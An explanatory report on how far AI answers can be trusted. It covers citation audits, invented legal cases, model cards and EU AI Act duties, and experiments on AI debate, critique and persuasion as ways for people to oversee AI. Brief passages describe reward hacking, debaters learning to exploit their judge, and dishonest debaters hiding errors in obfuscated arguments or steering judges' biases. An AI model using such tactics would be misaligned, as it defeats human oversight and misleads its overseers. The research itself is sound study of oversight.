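By 2026 most links in AI answers worked, but the cited pages often didn't support the claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 questions, using the team's own research agent. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent of the cited pages were on the right topic. Another AI model then judged whether each page supported the facts in the claim. The share that passed ranged from 39 per cent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

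When Onweller and colleagues let the agent search more, by raising its limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent with GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that a model confuses facts from different pages when it has to combine many of them.

The strict scoring probably makes the models look worse than they are. The judge failed a claim if its support was uncertain. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any the model had not meant it to cover. People had reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes another benchmark that gave much higher scores, from 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 per cent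 for Claude with search.

Two audits examined Google's AI Overviews, which far more people see. Xu and Iqbal (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, submitted 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and split the answers into 98,020 individual claims. The cited pages did not support 11 per cent of them. The newer audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (October 2026), covered 3,611 health questions. It estimates that the cited page supported only 56.7 per cent of the statements that had a citation. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8 per cent of all statements.

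At most 79.2 per cent of the statements in the health audit had a citation. If 56.7 per cent of those were supported, then at most about 45 per cent of all statements had a supporting citation. This is lower than the recall Liu and colleagues found in 2023, but it doesn't show that assistants have got worse, because the questions, products and judging all differed.

The two Google audits got very different results, perhaps because health questions are harder to answer faithfully than trending ones. The size of the unit being checked also matters, because a long statement fails if any part of it lacks support, and a short claim has fewer parts that could fail. Readers can probably expect most small claims in these answers to have some basis in the cited pages, but the link beside a sentence may not support all of it.

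The audits also disagree about source quality. Xu and Iqbal found the cited sites more credible than the other sites on Google's first page. In the health audit, the cited pages scored lower than the top search results on four of six criteria, with commercial sites such as WebMD appearing in place of universities and government bodies. Xu and Iqbal add that a source's quality is largely independent of how accurately the answer reflects it, so a citation to a respected source is little evidence that the source contains the claim.

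### Do people open the links?

Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The figure is self-reported, and some of those who say they click may do so rarely. The EBU and BBC mention that the *Financial Times* has lost 25 to 30 per cent of its traffic from search. This would fit with people reading a summary and stopping there, although search traffic can fall for other reasons.

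To check a cited claim, the reader has to open the link, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. Liu and colleagues' annotators took about four minutes for each answer with citations, including rating how fluent and useful it was. At that rate, someone who asks an assistant ten questions a day would need about 40 minutes a day to check the answers.

Links may influence even people who don't open them. Reeves's *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (2026) describes a survey on how citing news brands makes an assistant's answers plausible. CJR quotes BBC research that found people are more likely to trust an answer that cites a brand like the BBC, "even if it's incorrect".

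To find out whether visible sources help, researchers would need to show people right and wrong answers, each with and without links, and see which ones they accept. If links increased acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, they would make people more confident but no better at telling the two apart. A survey about trust can't separate greater confidence from better judgment.

### Invented cases in court

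Lawyers have strong reasons to check their citations, since opponents will look for mistakes and judges can punish lawyers who make them. Yet in 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up, as Hicks (2026) recalls in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

AI models still make mistakes when connected to a search engine. In 2026 a senior Crown prosecutor in England relied on a non-existent case before the High Court. The *Guardian* understands that the case came from an AI answer to a web search, according to a report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which specialised legal research tools with retrieval also gave false information, at rates of 17 to 33 per cent.

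Judges have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes an order by a federal judge in Mississippi that cited a non-existent decision and quoted invented passages of legislation. A law clerk had used an AI tool. In October 2026 an appeals court took the case away from the judge.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a worldwide database of court decisions about such errors. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reported a total of 2,334 cases as of 23 November 2026. There were 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by that date. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools. He told Robert that he didn't think there were "that many cases, all things considered".

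The database can't show how often AI tools invent cases. Charlotin generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so he misses any fake citation that nobody noticed. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many filings were prepared with AI and contained no mistakes, and nobody knows that number.

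The decline may also be smaller than it looks. The four quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. But Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of only 712 in late December 2025. Charlotin therefore seems to have found more than 200 of the older cases after 2025 ended, and he may yet find more from the most recent quarters.

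The kinds of error matter as much as the number. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* summarises LawDistrict's commercial analysis of 3,609 errors. In 53 per cent, the cited case did not exist. In 26 per cent, the case was real but the filing misrepresented it, and in 20 per cent, the filing quoted words that were not in the judge's opinion.

Anyone can catch an invented case by looking it up in public court records. Catching the other errors requires reading the opinion, so courts probably miss more of them, and their true share is likely higher than LawDistrict's figures suggest. If better tools eliminate invented cases first, lawyers will be left with the errors that take longest to find, as users of web assistants already are.

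### What a reader learns from a citation

When a reader opens a link and finds the claim there, she has verified that someone published it. Sometimes this is all she needs. If a brief states that a court rejected an argument, reading the court's opinion is enough to check the claim, because the claim is about what the opinion contains.

Most claims are about something other than a text, so a cited source can support a claim that is false. The page that dates the museum to 1931 may be wrong, and the answer's sentence would still count as fully supported. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this when they distinguish verifiability from factuality. To believe the date, the visitor also needs a reason to trust the page, perhaps because the museum runs it and has the founding documents. Otherwise she is relying on the publisher's track record instead of the assistant's.

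An answer can also be right when its citations are poor or missing. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread, such as one asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Chatbots rejected the false stories about three-quarters of the time and did better than ordinary search engines, although the AI summaries in search results did worse. The chatbots' results are a fair reason to begin with one.

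Omissions are the hardest errors to catch through citations, because a reader can check every link in an answer without learning what it left out. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports on a test in which the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Several models gave rules that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. For example, a patient in Scotland, where prescriptions are free, could follow a link to an official page about England, confirm that adults can be charged for prescriptions, and still be misled unless she already knew that the rules differ or searched for the Scottish ones.

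## Documents that state a system's sources and limits

A note that the prescription rule applied only in England would have saved the Scottish patient from the mistake. AI developers can write such notes in advance, in documents that describe the data they used, the tests they ran and the purposes the system is unsuitable for. A user can then judge whether her question resembles the cases the system handled well.

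### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. The people who assemble a dataset explain why they made it, what it contains and leaves out, how they collected and cleaned it, and which uses they advise against. Datasheets are mainly for engineers deciding whether to train a model on the data. A datasheet for a collection of mammograms might show that every image came from one make of scanner.

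Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describe a trained model for the people who will build on it or use it. A card lists intended and unsuitable uses and gives test results, ideally broken down by characteristics such as age or sex. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) shows how people can divide the writing, with developers reporting the test results and someone who studies the model's effects on society describing its biases and how people might misuse it.

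AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, which cover a whole product, including the filters and tools around the model. A system card usually reports scores on standard tests, attempts to make the system misbehave, and the safeguards the company added. It is most useful to researchers, regulators and business customers who want to know whether the system is safe enough.

A system card is much less useful for judging a single answer. Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot whether two drugs interact, and its system card reports 90 per cent correct answers on a medical exam. She would need to know whether the exam questions resemble hers, whether the testers let the model search the web, and whether she is using the same version. Even if the card included all this, the score wouldn't show whether the answer she got was right. A warning that the model is weak on recently approved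 drugs would help her more, because she would know when to look the answer up.

### Signed records for files

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, maintains a standard for recording the history of a single file, such as a photograph. The camera, editing program or AI generator attaches statements about how the file was made and edited. It also computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the whole record with a secret key. Anyone who receives the file can recompute the hash and check the signature.

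If both match, the recipient knows who signed the record and that nobody has changed the file since, but not whether the picture shows what its caption claims. A person could point a C2PA camera at a screen displaying a fake image and get a validly signed photograph of it. The record is also easy to lose, for instance in a screenshot, so a missing record is no evidence that a picture is fake.

### One use inside the stated scope and one outside

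In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) quote a model card's warning that the summary of a text longer than 1,024 tokens may leave out information from the end of the text. A token is a short piece of text, and 1,024 tokens are roughly 770 English words.

Suppose a tenant uses this model to summarise a 500-word letter from her landlord. The letter is within the model's limit, so if the model has done well in tests on similar short letters, she has reason to expect a good summary. She still has to compare the summary with the letter to find out whether it is correct.

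She then gives the model a 3,000-word lease with a clause on early termination on the last page. If the model reads only the first 1,024 tokens, about a quarter of the lease, it misses the clause. The summary may read just as smoothly as the first one, and she could not tell from it that the clause is missing. She can learn only from the card that the model's record on short texts no longer applies, much as a mammography system's record may not carry over to a new scanner.

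A use outside the stated scope can still give a correct result. The summary of the lease might be fine, for example, if the last pages contained only signatures. A developer can warn only about limits that somebody has noticed, so a use inside the scope may still fail.

### What developers write down

Liang and colleagues examined 74,970 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, as of October 2022. Only 32,111 of the models, or 43 per cent, had a card, but these accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

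| Section of the card | All cards with this section | 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers most often left out the sections that a user needs to judge whether the model suits her task. Liang and colleagues found performance results in only 26.9 per cent of evaluation sections, or about 4 per cent of all cards. The true share may be higher, since automatic sorting of sentences can miss some results and developers may have put others elsewhere.

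Later studies found similar gaps. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models that found disclosed training datasets for 14 per cent and information about bias for 18 per cent. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that about 60 per cent of 100 sampled cards described uses for which the model was unsuitable.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 had model cards, and 75.2 per cent had safety-specific fields. But the safety sections often contained only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", which don't help users decide which answers to doubt.

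Among these 500 models, Chae and colleagues found no meaningful link between the number of downloads and how much governance information a card contained. *Learning From the Best* (2026), however, cites a study in which the 1,000 most-downloaded models had better cards than the 1,000 least-downloaded. Both findings can be right, because Chae and colleagues compared popular models only with one another and counted keywords, whereas the other study rated the quality of the documentation.

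Large AI companies disclose little about some matters that affect a track record. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. According to its website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team made several indicators stricter and scored some companies, including xAI, for the first time. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, did not disclose how much computing power it used for training, though it had the year before.

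Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. If the test questions were in the training data, the model may reproduce memorized answers, and its score is then a poor guide to how it will do on new questions. Users can't correct for this unless they know how large the overlap is.

### Do the documents change what users do?

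Liang and colleagues tested whether model cards affect downloads by adding detailed cards to 42 popular models that had almost no documentation. They compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with those of 92 similar models whose pages they left alone.

In one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 10.6 to 47.5), with no significant change in the comparison group. In the other batch of 26, they rose by 2.2 per cent, about the same as the comparison group's 2.4. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This isn't convincing, because by the dates they give, Thanksgiving fell within the three weeks after upload for both batches.

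Even a consistent rise would show only that cards attract users. A good card should sometimes discourage people from using a model, as when the tenant learns that the model can't handle her lease. A better experiment would give people tasks inside and outside a model's scope, show the card to half the people, and test whether it helped them choose when to use the model. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites a study in which interactive model cards helped users understand how a model behaves. That understanding may lead to better choices, but researchers would have to measure those choices as well.

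### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this documentation. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed several deadlines.

| Duty | Who must fulfil it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Providers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; from 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products |
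| Machine-readable marking of generated content (Article 50) | Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Since 2 August 2026; since 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market by the earlier date |
| Technical documentation and a public summary of training content (Article 53) | Providers of general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025; from 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by the earlier date |

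Article 13 comes closest to requiring a useful statement of scope. The instructions must describe the system's intended purpose, its measured accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people. The provider must help the organisation using the system to interpret its outputs and oversee it.

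Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* lists medical devices among the products with the August 2028 deadline. Hospitals that buy mammography software therefore can't yet rely on Article 13 for this information, although medical-device law already requires its own instructions.

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark what their systems generate so that software can recognise it as artificial. The mark shows where content came from but doesn't indicate whether it is true. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirms that the grace period for older systems has ended.

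Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must also disclose that AI produced it. But Mondaq's *Yes, August 2 Still Matters* (2026) notes an exemption for text that has undergone human review or editorial control. A reader who sees no disclosure can't tell whether a person wrote the text or reviewed a machine's draft. The exemption also doesn't require the publisher to say what the reviewer checked.

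Article 53 requires companies to prepare technical documentation for authorities and for other companies that build on their models, and to publish a summary of the training content. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The summary can help copyright holders find out whether a company used their work. It is less helpful for judging an answer, because a model may be wrong about a subject that its training data covered well.

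### Recording who checked a claim

Cards describe whole systems, so a user can't learn from them whether anyone has already checked a particular claim. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge*, propose recording such checks in "Knowledge Objects". Each contains a claim, the evidence for it, its scope and limits, and a record of who validated it.

In their example, Bob, a programmer, asks an AI assistant whether one shared object should manage all of a web application's database connections. The assistant advises against it and shows him a Knowledge Object. Its claim is that this design causes errors when the application receives more than 100 requests a second. Its scope is applications built with Java and Spring, two common programming tools. Its evidence is load test results and 12 reports on past failures. Alice, a senior engineer, validated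 the claim on 15 January 2024 for web services, but not for batch processing.

Bob can rely on Alice's check if he is building a busy online shop, but not if he is writing a program that processes bills overnight, one batch at a time, because nobody has validated the claim for that use.

Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that human checking would slow everything down. They reply that one engineer can validate a claim and 99 others can then use the result. If the check takes half an hour, 100 engineers would spend 50 hours doing it separately. Less important claims can be labeled "unvalidated" until somebody has time to check them.

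The saving is real, but everyone after Alice relies on her judgment, and any mistake she made will reach all of them with her name attached. The example shows how errors could enter the record. Six weeks later, Bob's program freezes because of a shared connection object on a read-only copy of a database, and he adds a note that the claim does not apply to some read-only copies. His note may well be wrong, because a freeze caused by the shared object looks like another case of the problem Alice warned about. Future users would still see the note as a refinement.

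A second reviewer could catch such mistakes, at extra cost. The proposal is untested. Liu and colleagues want pilot projects within two years to measure whether people make fewer errors using validated objects.

### Rating how far finished work depends on AI

*AI to Learn 2.0* (Shintani, 2026) proposes a way to rate finished work, such as a report, a program or an equation. The makers may use opaque AI to produce the work, but others must be able to use, inspect and justify the result without that AI. With the work, the makers hand over a record of how they used AI and what they checked, a statement of where the work applies, a rule for what to do when it fails, and a note of what it needs to run.

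Reviewers score seven aspects of the work from 0 to 4, including how much it still depends on opaque generation. The score for this aspect is 0 if routine use still calls on the original AI, or if the work is mostly an unexamined AI output. It is 4 if people can use, inspect and change the work without that AI. Whatever its total score, the work needs at least 3 on this aspect and on three others to pass: human authority over its release, stated limits, and protection of information.

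An essay that a chatbot wrote and a student handed in unchanged gets only 1 for dependence. People can read it without the chatbot, but the teacher would be treating the chatbot's text as evidence of what the student understands. If the student also defends the essay in an oral exam, the score rises to 3, but the work still fails because its documentation of limits and data protection is too weak.

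Shintani also scores an equation that an AI system found in data. It gets 22 out of 28 overall, including 4 for dependence because anyone can read and use it. It still fails because nobody has written down where it applies, so it gets 1 for stated limits. A version with a stated scope and tests of where it breaks down scores 27 and passes.

Suppose an AI system studied pendulums that swing no more than 10 degrees to either side and found that T = 2π√(L/g), where T is the time for one full swing, L the length and g the acceleration due to gravity. Within the tested range, the formula is wrong by at most 0.2 per cent. For a pendulum one metre long, it gives 2.01 seconds, but if the pendulum swings 90 degrees to either side, the true time is about 2.37 seconds, or 18 per cent longer. The angle doesn't appear in the formula, so a user who has only the formula can't tell that it is less accurate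 for wide swings.

A system with a low score for dependence can still be reliable. A mammography AI would score 0 because each new reading requires the opaque network, but trials support its use with radiologists. Shintani accepts that other rules may suit live services like this. Alpöge's Lean proof would probably score well for dependence, since anyone can check it without Claude.

Shintani assigned all these scores personally and calls the thresholds provisional. Independent reviewers would have to rate the same work and reach similar scores to show that the scale is dependable.

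### Cost, self-reporting and secrecy

Liang and colleagues needed an average of 40 minutes to write each detailed card, which is little for a model that thousands of people use, though some developers may object that documentation takes too much time. The tests behind a good card can take far longer than the writing, as they do in breast screening.

AI can help write model cards. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes a language model that drafted cards and left considerably more sections empty when it had no research paper about the model being documented. That is the right behaviour, because a language model could only invent the result of a test that nobody ran.

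A more serious objection is that developers are describing their own products. Liang and colleagues point out that model cards don't go through peer review. Still, other people can test a developer's specific claims. If a card reports 92 per cent accuracy on a public test, anyone who has the model can rerun it. But Wan and colleagues found that the large companies often gave too little detail for others to reproduce their evaluations, and that only some let outsiders test models before release. Users have good reason to give less weight to results that nobody outside the company can repeat.

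Companies also want to keep their training data secret from competitors and from people who might sue them. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found in March that leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, had not published the summary that the AI Act requires. Four of the five summaries they assessed from other developers met their standard, so small teams can do the work. But small open-source teams have less to lose by publishing, so their example doesn't show that disclosure would be harmless for a leading company.

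A company can disclose much of what a user needs to know while giving away few secrets. For example, it can report what share of the test questions appeared in its training data without releasing the data, and list the kinds of question its model often gets wrong.

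## Experiments on people judging answers they could not produce

A warning about a model's weak points tells a user when to be careful, but she still has to judge the answer in front of her. Measuring how well people do this is hard because researchers need questions whose answers they know and the user doesn't. They can't score her judgment without knowing the right answer, and if she knows it too, they learn nothing about how she judges answers beyond her ability.

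One solution is to hide information from the judge, such as a text that the AI systems advising her have read. Another is to recruit judges who know little about a subject that experts understand.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two systems argue for different answers, and a person picks the winner. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. For each question they kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The judges saw the question and both answers but not the story.

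Two copies of an AI model read the story, and the researchers assigned one answer to each. In every round, both wrote an argument of up to 150 words at the same time. From the second round on, each could respond to the other's earlier arguments. They could also quote the story, and software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. After three rounds, the judge read the transcript and gave her answer as a level of confidence between 5 and 95 per cent.

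For comparison, the researchers had a single AI adviser argue for one answer and respond to questions. In half of these cases, they assigned it the wrong answer.

| What the judge had | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |
| The story itself | About 89%, from an earlier study | 92.5% |

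After a debate, people who had not read the story did about as well as those who had read it in the earlier study. They were also more accurate when they were more confident. When Khan and colleagues kept only judgments made with at least 75 per cent confidence, 65 per cent of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94 per cent of those.

Debate's advantage over a single adviser depends partly on how often the adviser is wrong. In this experiment the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would have scored 50 per cent. If the adviser had been right nine times in ten, the same judge would have scored 90 per cent, slightly more than the judges scored with debate. The experiment therefore shows that debate protects people from an adviser that may be misleading them, but not that debate is better than a good adviser.

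### When the judge can see everything

The debaters' quotations may also account for much of the judges' success. Perhaps the judges benefited from reading the passages that mattered, without getting better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones.

Other results make this plausible. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered alone when the debaters had no information hidden from the judges.

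Carro and colleagues then ran their own experiments without a hidden text. They recruited people with no expertise in ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

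Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, but fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after a conversation with a single adviser. The gain from debate is smaller than it looks, because that group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Its final score matches 53 right answers from 92 people, and a group of that size would do at least that well by guessing about one time in eleven.

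In a separate set of participants, accuracy rose from 52 to 63 per cent after they read debates, although this gain was not significant once the researchers corrected for running many tests. Discussing the question in small groups afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Weighting each person's vote by their confidence worked better, raising the accuracy of group decisions from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

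Debate therefore seems to help people somewhat even without a hidden text. But a group that gets a third of two-choice questions wrong isn't reliable enough to settle whether an AI system's answer is true.

Companies would like to use AI models as judges because people are slow and expensive. In the same project, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. Most other AI judges showed no clear gain. The 2026 paper *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* describes a format in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement instead of competing. This format improved the weakest AI judges' results by 6.3 per cent on average compared with debate, but made stronger judges' results slightly worse.

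Debate can also be used to train models. Carro and colleagues cite *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that this training makes them less prone to reward hacking, or getting high marks from a judge without doing the task properly. They add that in another experiment the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

### One critique instead of a debate

A method that needs fewer resources is to have an AI model critique an answer once and give the critique to the person checking it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) in which these critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and in AI-written code. The critiques sometimes described flaws that did not exist.

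False alarms waste time, and a checker who believes them will reject good work. They do less harm when she can test the critique. If it names an input on which a program supposedly fails, she can run the program on that input. If it only calls the program badly designed, she has to judge the design herself, which she may be unable to do. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models produce answers that are harder to criticise, although those models are also better critics.

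Elasky and colleagues measured how often judges accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones, but their judges were AI models. One model solved programming problems or visual puzzles and argued for its solution, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Adding the critic improved the judgments in three of five combinations of models, where the judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

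In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. Those judges also checked the solutions much less often when there was a critic, and treated its opinion as testimony. People can do the same, as radiologists did when they followed wrong suggestions about mammograms. A critique helps only if the person reading it checks the flaw it describes.

### How little a judge might need to read

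Theorists have studied how much of an argument a human judge would have to check if each side tried to expose the other's mistakes. Suppose one AI system gives a total for 1,048,576 entries in a company's accounts, and a second system disputes it. The judge asks the first system for the subtotal of each half and checks that the two add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong, and the second system points to it. After 20 rounds of halving, one entry is left, and the judge can look it up.

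Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge's share of the work can be very small for a very wide class of problems. If a circuit of s simple logical operations can compute the answer, the judge needs to inspect at most log₂ s + 3 bits of the debate, or about 33 bits for a billion operations.

The method works for the accounts because the second system can find the wrong half. A dishonest system might instead break a false claim into many plausible parts, so that the opposing system can detect that the conclusion is wrong but can't locate the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a form of debate intended to prevent it.

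The theory also depends on a person getting the last question right. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) represents human judgment as an oracle that answers yes or no to any single question, but real people make mistakes. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical result that systematic mistakes by judges could let a dishonest debater win, presumably by steering the dispute towards questions that people tend to get wrong.

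### Persuasion and truth

Style alone can cause such mistakes. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit common biases while keeping to the facts of the story. They did this for both true and false accusations, and it moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Switching which side was rewritten therefore changed the result by about 17 points. Ordinary slanted arguments may have a smaller effect, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge.

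Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied persuasion without an opponent in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June. In text conversations about British policy, AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did. When an AI system asked for charitable donations, it had more than three times the effect of professional fundraisers.

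The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they wrote. They normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (correlation 0.05).

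These results are worrying for anyone who relies on people to judge AI answers, though opinions about policy usually can't be marked right or wrong. The AI's influence also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people contacted again five to ten months later, but that doesn't help anyone who had already acted on its advice.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used questions with right answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Each person discussed five of them with an adviser. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and one that had always been wrong 21 per cent. Without this feedback, the AI that had always been right persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48 per cent, but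 the researchers found no reliable difference.

Defenders of debate reply that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an opponent can attack it. The best evidence comes from Khan and colleagues, who selected the most persuasive of several arguments a model had produced and measured their effect on an AI judge. More persuasive arguments made the judge less accurate when it heard a single adviser but more accurate when it heard two debaters, because persuasion improved the case for the right answer more than the case for the wrong one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) also reports that its results support the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But that study used subjective questions, so its results are evidence about whether models argue better for what they believe, not about whether debate favors true answers.

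Khan and colleagues' result probably depends on the verified quotations. As they acknowledge, a debater without them could invent a different story, and the judge could not tell. They also used models trained to be honest, so a model trained to deceive might argue falsehoods better. Jones and colleagues found that arguments for true answers had an advantage only when people had been very confident beforehand, which suggests that people need some knowledge of their own to benefit from an argument's truth. An opponent's challenge helps most when it directs the judge to something she can check.

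### When a person makes the final decision

Even if people can recognise some mistakes, letting them overrule an AI system may make the results worse. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled earlier experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. According to MIT Sloan, they analysed 370 results from 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone.

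They expressed the difference as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary), with a small correction for small samples. Martech Zone, a marketing website, gives the value as −0.23. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the combination would score about 2.3 points lower. The website wrongly says that combinations did worse than either people or AI alone. The comparison was with whichever of the two did better alone. Suppose a doctor is right in 70 cases out of 100, an AI system in 90, and the doctor using the system in 85. The combination counts as a loss of 5 against the AI system, although the doctor improved by 15.

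Combining people with AI improved results in tasks where people alone did better than AI, and showed promise in creating content. It tended to worsen results in decision tasks. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, a blog post about the study, adds that results got worse when the people making the final decision were worse at the task than the AI, for instance in spotting fake reviews. A likely reason is that such people also find it hard to tell which of the AI's answers are wrong.

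People judging answers they could not have produced are usually in this position. But the experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and an average over many tasks can't show whether a particular person should keep a veto. A veto may also be worth a small loss of accuracy if it prevents rare but disastrous mistakes, which barely affect average accuracy.

### Reviewing twice as much code

Participants in an experiment have time to read what they judge, but people at work may not. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and merging it makes it part of the program.

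By April 2026 the average developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
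| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of pull requests that a person approved without comment stayed at about half. Pull requests labelled as AI-authored took about 20 per cent longer than comparable ones to go from first human review to merging. Reviewers were therefore not ignoring AI-written code, but they could not give everything the same attention.

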